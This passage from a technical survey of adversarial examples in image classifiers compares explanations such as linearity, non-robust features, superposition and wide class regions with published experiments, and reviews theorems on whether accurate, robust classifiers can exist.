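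For GoogLeNet, DeepFool's changes had an average L2 size of 0.19% of the picture's L2 size, against 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. This comparison disadvantages the older method, which suits L-infinity and had to use a single ε large enough to fool the network on 90% of the pictures. Comparing DeepFool with the slow search that Szegedy and colleagues used for the ostriches is more informative. On one CIFAR-10 network, their averages were almost the same, 2.3% and 2.4%, but DeepFool needed about a second per picture and the older search more than fifty. Since two different searches stopped at about the same distance, both are probably close to the minimum, although neither proves it.

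Gradient attacks can also aim for a particular label. Bastounis and colleagues show a photograph of a peacock that a convolutional network labels correctly. The same network labels three altered copies, which look the same to a person, as a scorpion, a Rottweiler and a toaster. They say experiments suggest that all convolutional networks have this weakness and that it applies to almost any image. Some attackers don't need to hide the change, because no person will check the picture. The survey cites coin-sized stickers on objects, printed sheets attached to clothing, and coloured spectacles that fool face recognition.

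### Where the linear account falls short

A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many regions, and its gradient changes only at the boundaries between them. In its simplest form, the linear account predicts that a picture and its adversarial copy lie in the same region. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested this in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* with an algorithm that finds every boundary crossed by the straight line between two pictures.

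The line from a picture to its fast-gradient copy crossed many regions. In one set of tests on ordinary networks, it crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions as a line of the same length in a random direction. Many crossings would not undermine the linear explanation if the gradient stayed about the same throughout, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also measured the gradient. The gradient at the original picture differed from the gradients along the way by more than 250% on average. They conclude that the linear explanation's basic assumption is false.

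Their result rules out the tangent as an accurate model of the network, but the attack can work with a much less accurate approximation because it adds up small effects over thousands of pixels. Suppose that in the worked example the gradient gives the right sign for only 60% of the pixel values. The correct signs outnumber the wrong ones by a fifth of the total, so the score shifts by about 0.19, which is a fifth of the worst case and still eleven times the typical random shift.

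The claim that networks are fragile because they are too linear is harder to defend. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that paths of the same length crossed up to five times fewer linear regions in networks trained to resist attacks, so the robust networks were more linear. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) cites further evidence that less linear classifiers aren't more robust, and that some adversarial examples violate local linearity. Mądry and colleagues found successful changes that pointed partly against the gradient at the original picture, which would be impossible if the score were linear. The arithmetic also doesn't explain why training leaves such small margins relative to the gradients.

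### Stable under noise, unstable under attack

The gap between chosen and random changes is very large in real networks too. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) first tried to flip each picture's label by moving the picture along the gradient of the loss, and recorded the L2 size of the smallest change that worked. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each picture they had flipped, with sizes up to a fixed multiple of that smallest change, and counted the picture as flipped if even one of them altered its label.

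For the three smaller collections, they trained a separate network for each pair of classes. The figures below are medians over a selection of those pairs. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they used two existing networks.

| Test images | Values per image | Flipped by chosen change | Of these, flipped by noise up to 5 times as large | Up to 10 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
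| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | almost none | 1.4% |

An attack that changed no pixel value by more than 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1, made a CIFAR-10 network trained to tell cats from aeroplanes mislabel a cat. *Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?* (Sutton, 2024) reports that 2,000 random changes to the same picture altered some values by as much as 1.6, more than the whole range from black to white, but only 83 of them changed the label. For an aeroplane, an attack of at most 0.05 succeeded, while random changes of up to 0.3 changed the label only 4 times in 2,000.

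Sutton and colleagues explain this by the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. Let the boundary near a picture be flat and at distance ε. To cross it, a change must move the picture by ε in one particular direction, and movement in any other direction is wasted. A random change of length δ in n dimensions typically moves the picture only about δ/√n in that direction. With 3,072 values and noise five times as long as the smallest attack, this is 0.09ε, less than a tenth of what it needs. They prove that the chance of crossing is at most

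½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2),

which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

The formula gives the right trend but predicts far too few flips. For CIFAR-10 and noise ten times the attack's length, the bound is about one in ten million per draw, so 2,000 draws should almost never flip a picture. In the experiment, 2,000 draws flipped about 40% of the pictures. The most likely reason is that the attack searched along only one direction, so the nearest boundary was often closer than the recorded ε. If it was 40% closer, even a flat boundary would produce about one flip in 2,000 draws. Curved boundaries may also contribute. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) extends the comparison to curved boundaries and finds that networks still resist random noise much better than changes chosen to fool them if the curvature is small enough. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi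 and Fawzi, 2015) had shown that, for linear classifiers, this advantage grows with √n.

Sutton and colleagues model two classes as half-balls with their flat faces towards each other. If there is a gap between the faces, the chance that random noise flips a label approaches zero as the dimension rises, but if the faces touch, it stays above a fixed level in any dimension. A small gap is therefore enough to keep random tests from revealing the weakness, but it does not protect against an attacker.

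### What a test with noise can show

If the decision boundary is flat, the error rate on noisy copies of an image determines the image's distance from the boundary. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and for Gaussian noise that part follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ as the noise on each pixel. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) gives the example of a linear model that errs on 1% of noisy copies when σ is 0.1, which puts the boundary 0.23 away from the image. With 3,072 pixel values, the noisy copies lie about 5.5 away, so even a 1% error rate implies an error about 24 times closer. The paper reports that most test images for real networks fall near this prediction.

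A tester learns much less from finding no errors. If 2,000 noisy copies with σ = 0.1 all keep their label, the error rate is probably below 0.15%, and a flat boundary would be at least 0.30 away. A billion copies without an error would raise that minimum distance only to about 0.58. Both distances also assume a flat boundary, which the test doesn't check.

Training on noisy pictures helps little either, because random noise leaves a weighted sum unchanged on average. The fast gradient sign method fooled the maxout network on 89.4% of digits, and still fooled it on 86.2% after the network was trained with random changes of the same size per pixel. When Sutton and colleagues trained on noise of up to 1 per pixel value, the test accuracy of the network that tells aeroplanes from cars fell from 96.5% to 84.0%, and their attack still changed the label of 74% of the pictures the network got right.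 For cars and birds, that share rose from 86% to 99%.

Noise can support a guarantee if it becomes part of the classifier. In a 2019 paper, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter define a new classifier that returns the label the network gives most often to noisy copies of a picture. On ImageNet they certified 49% accuracy against any change of L2 size below 0.5. The certificate depends on how often the network gives the most common label, which a moderate number of copies can estimate. Sutton and colleagues, who discuss the paper, argue that methods of this kind need exponentially many noisy copies to detect an attack reliably, but the certificate doesn't require finding the rare copy that fails. The certificate applies only to the new classifier, so the original network may still have an adversarial example well inside the certified distance.

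## Why decision boundaries lie so close to ordinary images

An attack can make thousands of tiny changes that add up to move a picture across a nearby decision boundary, but this does not explain why training puts the boundary so close. Researchers have looked for the cause in the training data, in how a network stores what it has learned, and in the shape of the region of pictures it assigns to each class. These explanations concern trained networks, whereas some theorems about fragility apply to any classifier.

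### Patterns that predict the label

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT trace adversarial examples to the data in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person could see it, and that ordinary photo datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but that a small change can reverse. If so, a network trained only for accuracy will rely on such patterns, and an attacker can reverse them without altering anything a person would notice.

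"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, so that f tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive even when an attacker changes every picture, by up to the allowed amount, to make y·f(x) as low as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

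The weighted sum with 3,072 weights of 0.01 could be such a feature. Changing each pixel value by 8/255 can shift it by 0.96. If y·f(x) averages 0.5 on unaltered pictures, this attack lowers the average to −0.46, and the feature then indicates the wrong class almost as strongly as it indicated the right one before.

To test whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong class for each CIFAR-10 training picture and altered the picture slightly, by at most 0.5 in L2 norm, so that an ordinary network would give it that class. They then relabelled each picture with the chosen class, so the pictures look mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

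In one version they chose the wrong classes at random, so the visible content of a picture was almost unrelated to its label. The new network labelled 63.3% of the clean CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, where guessing would give 10%. In another version the wrong class followed a fixed rule, so that every cat might have the label "deer". A network that learned from visible content would label clean cats "deer" and get almost everything wrong, but this one got 43.7% right. On a reduced version of ImageNet the two figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. Networks trained on the original data scored 95.3% on CIFAR-10 and 96.6% on the reduced ImageNet.

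The fixed rule guards against a possible flaw in the random version. The small changes might add a little visible evidence for the new class, and Gabriel Goh found that a network can get some accuracy from this evidence. Under the fixed rule, much stronger visible evidence for the wrong answer works against it.

Another objection, raised in the comment *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, is that the new network copies the old one, because the altered pictures carry information about the old network's answers. Ilyas and colleagues reply that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new one can't be copying weights. The new network instead learns to rely on the same features as the old one, which is what Ilyas and colleagues set out to show.

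### Adversarial examples without features

The best objection is an experiment by Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He aimed to fool one CIFAR-10 network without fooling ten others trained from different random starts. Each step of the search lowered the target network's loss for the wrong class and the other networks' average loss for the right one. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, this attack succeeded 98.6% of the time, about as often as the ordinary projected gradient attack. But its examples fooled a newly trained network into giving the same wrong class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the ordinary attack's examples.

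He then repeated the relabelling experiment under the fixed rule. A new network trained on ordinary adversarial examples of this size classified 23.7% of clean pictures correctly. A network trained on his examples classified only 2.5% correctly and gave the shifted label ("deer" for a cat) 75.9% of the time. It had learned from what the pictures visibly show, because his changes contained no other pattern that predicts the label.

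Nakkiran also constructed a task in which, he argues, the data have no non-robust features. The pictures are all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or +1 and noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of them have the wrong label. A simple linear classifier solves this task and withstands any change of up to 0.9 per pixel value. Nakkiran then trained a ResNet18, an 18-layer network, on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A change of only 0.01 per pixel value flipped this network's answer on almost every test picture, but a ResNet18 that he stopped after one pass through the data was robust. To fit the wrong labels, the first network had to make its scores very steep.

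Ilyas and colleagues answer that they never claimed non-robust features were the only cause. They also point out that a new network learns nothing from Nakkiran's examples, which don't transfer. This strengthens the link between transfer and shared features. In their own experiments, adversarial examples made for a ResNet-50 transferred best to the architectures that learned most from the relabelled pictures.

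Both results can be right if some adversarial examples depend on non-robust features and others don't. In that case, removing those features from the training data shouldn't be enough to make a network robust. Ilyas and colleagues had also tried removing them. They started with a network that had been adversarially trained, meaning that each training step attacked the pictures and then taught the network to label the altered versions correctly. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and altered it until this robust network's last hidden layer gave nearly the same values for both. They gave the altered picture the training picture's label, so that mainly the features used by the robust network still predicted the label. Ordinary training on the new pictures produced a network that did well on both clean and attacked images.

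Li, Wang and colleagues later got less favourable results in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), where they repeated the experiment with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. Robust accuracy was at most about 19% for changes of L2 size up to 0.5. So either most of the vulnerability remained after the filtering, or the filtering was very incomplete.

Li and colleagues also question whether non-robust features are useful in general. They trained networks by ordinary supervised training and by three self-supervised methods, which use pictures without labels. One of these hides patches of a picture and has the network fill them in. They then measured how well a linear classifier could read the class from what each network had learned. On a version of CIFAR-10 with only non-robust features, the worst of the four methods kept 31% of the accuracy it reached on ordinary pictures.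 With only robust features, the worst method kept 79%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training.

That conclusion narrows the original claim more than it refutes it. The visible content of these pictures comes from an unrelated photograph, and nothing in training without labels makes a network record a faint pattern instead. A pattern can predict labels well and still be of little use for filling in patches. Li and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transfer well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the architecture is the same. One would expect this if each kind of training picks up different faint patterns.

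### Whether people respond to the same changes

If adversarial changes contain real patterns from the data, people might be slightly sensitive to them too. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports that people can often guess which label a machine gives to an adversarial image. Many of those images were visibly strange, such as collages or television static. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues object that people made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by a short list of possible answers. When the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement between people and networks fell to near chance.

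Neither study settles whether people respond to the faint changes that made adversarial examples surprising. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They showed people two altered copies of the same photograph, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like something the photograph didn't show, such as a cat. One copy carried a change designed to make networks classify it as a cat. The other carried the same change flipped left to right, which keeps its size but breaks its match with the picture. The changes ranged from 2 to 16 brightness steps per pixel value.

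Nearly 400 people took part, and they picked the copy that networks favoured 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The result was about the same when the second copy carried a change towards a third class instead of a flipped change, so people weren't merely choosing the less damaged picture. The bias grew with the size of the change.

The effect is real but small, and it appears when the question forces people to ignore the obvious content of the photograph. It suggests that at least some adversarial changes contain patterns that are weakly visible to people, which supports the feature account. It doesn't mean that people mistake a vase for a cat. Veerabadran and colleagues made their changes by attacking several networks at once, which favours changes that transfer to other networks. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether people respond to examples like Nakkiran's,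 which fool only one network.

### Features that share directions

Unlike the feature account, which concerns the patterns a network uses, the superposition account concerns how it stores them. Each layer represents an image as a list of numbers, one per neuron. Many researchers model this list as a sum of directions, one for each feature, weighted by how strongly the feature is present. A layer with n neurons has room for at most n directions at right angles to each other, but it can store more features if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This works on ordinary inputs because only a few features are present at a time.

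If the directions v₁, v₂ and so on have length 1, and feature i has strength aᵢ, then reading off feature j gives

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ),

where h is the layer's list of numbers and the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is interference. Suppose that a feature for "ship" has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features. A typical picture contains two of these at strength 1, so the interference is 0.2, and the network can learn to ignore any reading below 0.3. An attacker who raises all 50 by just 0.1 produces an interference of 0.5. The network then detects a ship, although nothing ship-like has been added to the picture. This is the same accumulation of small effects as before, but over features inside the network instead of pixels.

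Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition causes adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on very small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. The features are known, so one can measure superposition exactly, as the number of features stored per neuron. Superposition increases when each feature is rarer in the training data, because rare features seldom interfere with each other.

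Gorton and Lewis trained 30 of these networks, varying how rare the features were, and attacked each with a change 10% as long as an average input. In general, the more superposition a network had, the more harm the attack did. Networks were noticeably less vulnerable when their features formed opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of superposition. Changing the rarity of the features also changes the test data, which makes the networks harder to compare, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this bias should work against their result.

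They also tested causation in the opposite direction. Adversarial training made the small networks more robust and left them with fewer features per neuron. On average, features overlapped about twice as much in a non-robust network as in a robust one.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, links this result to non-robust features. He used the same kind of network but gave it 30 strong features, with values of up to 6, and 70 faint ones, with values of up to 0.2, to stand in for non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 faint features at all four levels of rarity he tried. Ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels. Adversarial training therefore left the network fewer features to store, and there was less superposition.

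The result is tidy partly because of how he set up the experiment. The attack is 10% as long as an average input. Its length is therefore 1 or more, at least five times the largest value a faint feature can take, so a network gains almost nothing by reconstructing a feature that the attack can easily wipe out. These networks also reconstruct their inputs rather than classify them, so a "non-robust" feature here is only a faint one and doesn't predict a label. The experiment shows that the two explanations can fit together, but not that they do so in an image classifier.

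### Measuring superposition in larger networks

Nobody knows the true features of an image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. For each of several ResNet18 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates the first one's activity by combining a few entries from a long list of learned directions. At the same number of entries, the approximations were more accurate for the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. They also found that a many-step attack increased the number of active entries in the last part of an ordinary ResNet18 from 126 to about 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many interfering features.

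In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) use a different measure and reach a different answer. They also train a sparse autoencoder, but then calculate each entry's share of the total activity and take the exponential of the Shannon entropy of these shares. They call the result the number of effective features. It is 8 if eight entries are equally active, and close to 1 if one dominates. They divide it by the number of neurons to measure superposition.

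If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce this number. On images of handwritten digits and clothing, it fell by up to 60% with ten classes, but rose with only two, in some cases doubling. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late ones. When Bereska and colleagues made the network a quarter as wide, the rise in the late layers disappeared. They interpret this to mean that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while one without it becomes robust by dropping them.

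This is the best evidence against a simple version of the superposition account. It isn't decisive, because both studies depend on sparse autoencoders, whose results vary with their settings, and because the number of features is a poor guide to how they overlap. A network could store more features and still be more robust if it arranged them better, as the opposite pairs suggest. Researchers still need a way to change superposition directly in a real network and test whether its robustness changes as a result.

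Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, came closer to this by building networks with a bottleneck, a layer with fewer neurons than there are classes. In their artificial task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence, so they can recalculate it after any change to the input. They also derive the best L2 attack from the weights. To raise class k above class j, the change should be proportional to Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ), where W maps the input to the bottleneck and each w is the direction the network uses to compute a class score. The changes found by a gradient attack had a cosine similarity of between 0.92 and 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 means the same direction.

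Without the bottleneck, 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples. The true rule in this task is a simple sum, unlike any rule available for photographs, so a network with enough neurons can learn it exactly. A classifier that matches the true rule everywhere has no errors for an attack to find.

Stevinson and colleagues then put bottlenecks into vision transformers, networks that process a picture as a series of patches. For each successful attack, they measured how much it pushed the picture towards each of the other classes and compared this with the push predicted from the overlaps in the final layer. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 with a bottleneck of two neurons and 0.16 with ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten neurons, but the overlaps predicted their effects poorly. They therefore conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial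 vulnerability but not necessary.

### The region a network assigns to a class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the set of all pictures that a network confidently assigns to a class. For "cat", this is every picture that gets a "cat" probability above 0.9. They argue that if this set extends in nearly every direction through the space of pictures, every picture must be close to it, including pictures of dogs and aeroplanes. A small change to a picture of a dog is then enough to make the network confidently classify it as a cat.

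To sample the region, they fill a picture with random pixel values and repeatedly change it in the direction that raises the "cat" probability, resetting any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1. They stop when the probability passes 0.9. After collecting many such pictures, they measure how many directions the collection spreads out in. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

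where each λ is the variance of the collection along one of its principal directions. If the variance is the same in d directions and zero in the rest, the ratio is d.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with no robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A second measure, based on each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. For an ImageNet network, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Nearly all the sampled pictures looked like noise to a person.

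The probabilities are continuous, so any picture with a "cat" probability above 0.9 has a small ball of such pictures around it. The region therefore always has the full 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense, even for a very robust network. The participation ratio describes the region's shape, in particular how evenly the samples spread. It also depends on where the samples start. Random pictures have a ratio of 3,072, and if the search has to move them only a short way, the ratio will stay near 3,072. A high ratio therefore partly reflects how close the region lies to random noise.

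Salvatore and colleagues illustrate the link between dimension and distance with an ellipsoid of dimension d in a space of dimension D, placed at random. Take a random picture and the centre of the ellipsoid. Each pixel value of either has a variance of 1/12, so their difference has a variance of 1/6. In the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, the whole difference counts. In the other d directions the difference has a length of about √(d/6), and the ellipsoid covers part of it. The expected squared distance is therefore about

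(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. With radii that they chose to roughly match a real network's region, the squared distance in their simulation falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one that fills all 3,072 dimensions.

The formula also shows that a region must be large as well as high-dimensional to be close. If R is close to zero, the two terms add up to D/6 whatever d is, so a tiny ball of full dimension is no closer than a single point. The model's distances are also larger than those of real attacks. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while changing every pixel value by 8/255 moves a picture by only 1.7.

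The main test of the idea compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from 0% to over 70%. More robust networks tended to have lower participation ratios and regions farther from random pictures. The most robust networks still had a ratio of about 250, far above the 10 of real photographs. A few of their classes had lower ratios, and some samples from those classes looked like real objects. For one network, the recognisable horses, dogs and deer came from regions with ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

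The correlation doesn't show whether wide regions cause fragility. Adversarial training teaches a network not to change its answer near the training pictures. This pushes the regions of the other classes away, so it could lower the participation ratio and raise robust accuracy without either causing the other. A network with 43% robust accuracy still had ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, so a network can become much more robust while its regions remain very wide.

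The threshold of 0.9 is also a problem because it picks out much more extreme pictures in a robust network than in an ordinary one. Robust networks usually give the right answer only 60% to 70% probability on real photographs, while ordinary ones often give it 95% or more. Dividing all of a network's scores by 10 would shrink the region above 0.9 without moving any decision boundary. Setting each network's threshold by its typical confidence on photographs would show how much of the correlation remains.

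### What would tell the explanations apart

The explanations are compatible. Faint patterns from the data may be among the features that a network packs into overlapping directions, and a network that responds to many faint patterns will probably give confident labels to a wide range of noise. They do differ in what they predict:

| Explanation | An adversarial example should transfer when | Robust training should |
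|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | both networks have learned the same faint patterns | make the network ignore those patterns |
| Superposition | both networks have similar overlaps between features | remove features, or rearrange them so that they interfere less |
| Wide class regions | (no specific prediction) | make the regions narrower in most directions |

The explanations differ most clearly on why attacks transfer from one network to another. In the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, every network learns the same features because the task contains no others. When the features occurred independently in the data, networks with different random starts arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the features occurred together in a fixed cyclic pattern, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. Shared features are therefore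 not enough for transfer, at least in a small network, because their arrangement also matters. A wide region can contain both examples that transfer and examples that don't, such as Nakkiran's, but its width doesn't explain why a particular change is one or the other.

The first two accounts don't easily explain Nakkiran's result with black and white pictures, where a ResNet18 became fragile by fitting wrong labels. The data contain no faint pattern that predicts the label, and a network shouldn't need to pack many features together to tell two classes apart, although he didn't measure whether it did.

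A more decisive experiment would vary the proposed causes separately. One could make two copies of a photograph collection and add a faint pattern to every picture, so that the pattern predicts the label in one copy and is random in the other. Networks of several widths could train on each copy, some with a penalty for giving confident labels to noise, and none on adversarial images. If non-robust features are the main cause, robust radii should shrink whenever the pattern predicts the label, even in wide networks. If superposition is the main cause, narrow networks should have smaller radii on both copies. If wide regions are themselves a cause, the penalty alone should enlarge the radii.

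The obstacle is controlling superposition. Gorton and Lewis have no method for setting the amount of superposition in a full-size network, and changing the network's width also changes its accuracy and how closely it fits wrong labels. Bereska and colleagues propose limiting superposition through the architecture, for example with activation functions that make neurons less likely to share features, and then measuring robustness.

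## Whether accurate and stable classifiers can be learned

The explanations so far concern networks that training has produced. One can also ask whether any classifier could do better, and here the published theorems seem to disagree. Some prove that adversarial examples are unavoidable, while others prove that an accurate classifier without them exists. Most of the conflict disappears if one separates three questions:

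- Existence: is there any rule, however complicated, that labels pictures correctly and keeps each label under small changes?
- Representation: can a network of a given size compute such a rule?
- Training: will a training procedure find it from the available pictures?

A "no" on existence would settle the other two questions, but a "yes" settles neither.

### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

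Nearly all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any equator. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, a random point is typically about 1/√n from the equator. A region that covers a noticeable share of the surface therefore comes close to almost every point. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, applied this fact to the errors of a classifier. Their theorem assumes that inputs come uniformly from a sphere of radius 1 and that the classifier mislabels a share μ of them. The average distance from a random input to the nearest error is then at most about

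z/√n,

where z is the number of standard deviations that a bell-curve variable exceeds with probability μ. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, z is 2.33 and the distance is about 0.10, whereas two random inputs lie about 1.41 apart. Errors are farthest away on average when they all sit in a cap around one pole, and in 500 dimensions even a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator.

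The theorem limits the stability of a classifier that makes errors, but it doesn't imply that every classifier makes them. Gilmer and colleagues studied the task of telling points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. A rule that compares an input's distance from the centre with 1.15 is always correct, and changing the input by less than 0.15 doesn't alter its answer. Finding this rule from examples is harder. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) points out that copying the label of the nearest training example fails on the outer sphere, because points there are generally closer to points on the inner sphere than to each other.

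Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million new points, but when they attacked it by moving points only along the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18. Networks of three designs all came close to the theorem's limit when tested while their error rates were still high enough to measure. So on this task, a network can become much more stable only by making fewer errors.

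The same isn't true of handwritten digits. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial set of errors that contains 1% of MNIST but lies an average L2 distance of 6.59 from the digits. A convolutional network they trained had a similar error rate, 0.7%, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away on average, so the error rate can't explain why they were so close.

### Classes that fill the space of pictures

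Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar theorem for pictures with pixel values from 0 to 1. They assume that the classifier gives every possible picture a label, and that the pictures of each class have a probability density that never exceeds some number U. If a class spreads evenly over all possible pictures, U is 1, and the more concentrated the class is, the larger U becomes. Consider a class whose label covers at most half of the space. A random picture from this class is either mislabelled or within an L2 distance ε of a different label, with probability at least

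1 − U e^(−2πε²) / (2πε).

If U is 1 and ε is 1, this probability is 99.97%. The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula, although two random pictures with 3,072 values lie about 23 apart. For classes this spread out, no accurate and stable classifier exists, so a better network or more data wouldn't help.

However, the formula's guarantee depends on U. Suppose that the pictures of cats filled a box covering 90% of the range of each pixel value, which is far more variety than real pictures of cats have. With 3,072 values, U would be 0.9 to the power −3,072, or about 10^140, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 7.1, four times the L2 size of a change of 8/255 to every value. Real photographs are far more concentrated than this. Salvatore and colleagues estimated that those of one class spread out in only about 20 directions. If they lie exactly on a surface of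 so few dimensions, U is infinite.

Shafahi and colleagues reply that adding random noise to every pixel value gives the class a positive volume and makes U finite. But with noise of up to 0.1 in either direction, U can be as large as 5^3,072, and the guarantee then starts at a distance of about 28, which is greater than the distance between two random pictures. The theorem is also weak for L-infinity changes, since it guarantees nothing at the usual limit of 8/255 even if U is 1.

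Experiments by Shafahi and colleagues suggest that the number of pixels isn't the cause of fragility. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels, and proved that doubling the width and height exactly doubles the L2 change needed to fool the best possible classifier. Adversarially trained networks followed this prediction. Digits of 56 by 56 pixels have about as many values as CIFAR-10 images, but networks trained on CIFAR-10 were much easier to fool. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this partly to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images, which lowers U. That is plausible, but the two datasets differ in many other ways, and nobody can measure U for either.

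### Classes that lie far apart

If images of different classes are never close to each other, an accurate and stable classifier exists. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L-infinity distance between each training image and the nearest one with a different label. For the last two collections below, they excluded a few duplicates and very noisy images.

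| Collection | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

Their theorem assumes that any two pictures from different classes are at least 2r apart, including pictures that nobody has collected. The classifier computes the distance from its input to the nearest member of each class and chooses the closest class. A picture of a cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from every other class. After a change smaller than r, it is still less than r from the cats and more than r from the others, so the label stays correct. If CIFAR-10's training pictures were typical of all such pictures, r would be 0.106, or 27 brightness steps per value.

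These distances are continuous scores with Lipschitz constant 1, and some networks built to have that constant can approximate any such function. Yang and colleagues also built proof-of-concept networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the collections. But the theorem's classifier needs the distance to every possible cat, and a training set contains only some of them. A new cat may be far from every dog in the training set and even farther from every cat in it.

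### A trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task in which every highly accurate classifier is fragile. As Yang and colleagues describe it, one input value equals the label, +1 or −1, occasionally with its sign flipped. Each of the other values follows a bell curve whose average is slightly above zero for one class and slightly below zero for the other.

Suppose the reliable value is right 95% of the time and a change of 0.1 can't reverse its sign. The 3,071 other values have averages of ±0.05 and a standard deviation of 1. Adding up these other values gives 99.7% accuracy, but an attacker who shifts each of them by 0.1 can reverse the sign of every average, which reduces accuracy to 0.3%. A classifier can use the other values to become more accurate only by giving up robustness.

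Yang and colleagues answer that this trade-off isn't inherent in image classification. The theorem's bell curves overlap, so its classes aren't separated, and it requires attacks at least twice as large as the average of each faint value. They argue that real classes are separated by much more than the size of the usual attack.

Their measurements can't establish that photographs allow both accuracy and robustness, because samples from the artificial task would also look well separated. With 50,000 samples from the example above, the closest two from different classes would differ by about 3.8 in at least one value, or 38 times the size of the attack. The distances are large because independent noise in thousands of values almost always produces a big difference in at least one of them. A classifier could be perfect and robust on those samples, but it would fail on new ones. Better evidence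 comes from people, who still recognise the objects in adversarial photographs.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

An existing rule is of little use if no network of practical size can compute it. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on the size of a network that fits noisy data smoothly. They make three main assumptions:

- The n training inputs have d dimensions and come from a distribution with the concentration property of the sphere, or from a mixture of such distributions.
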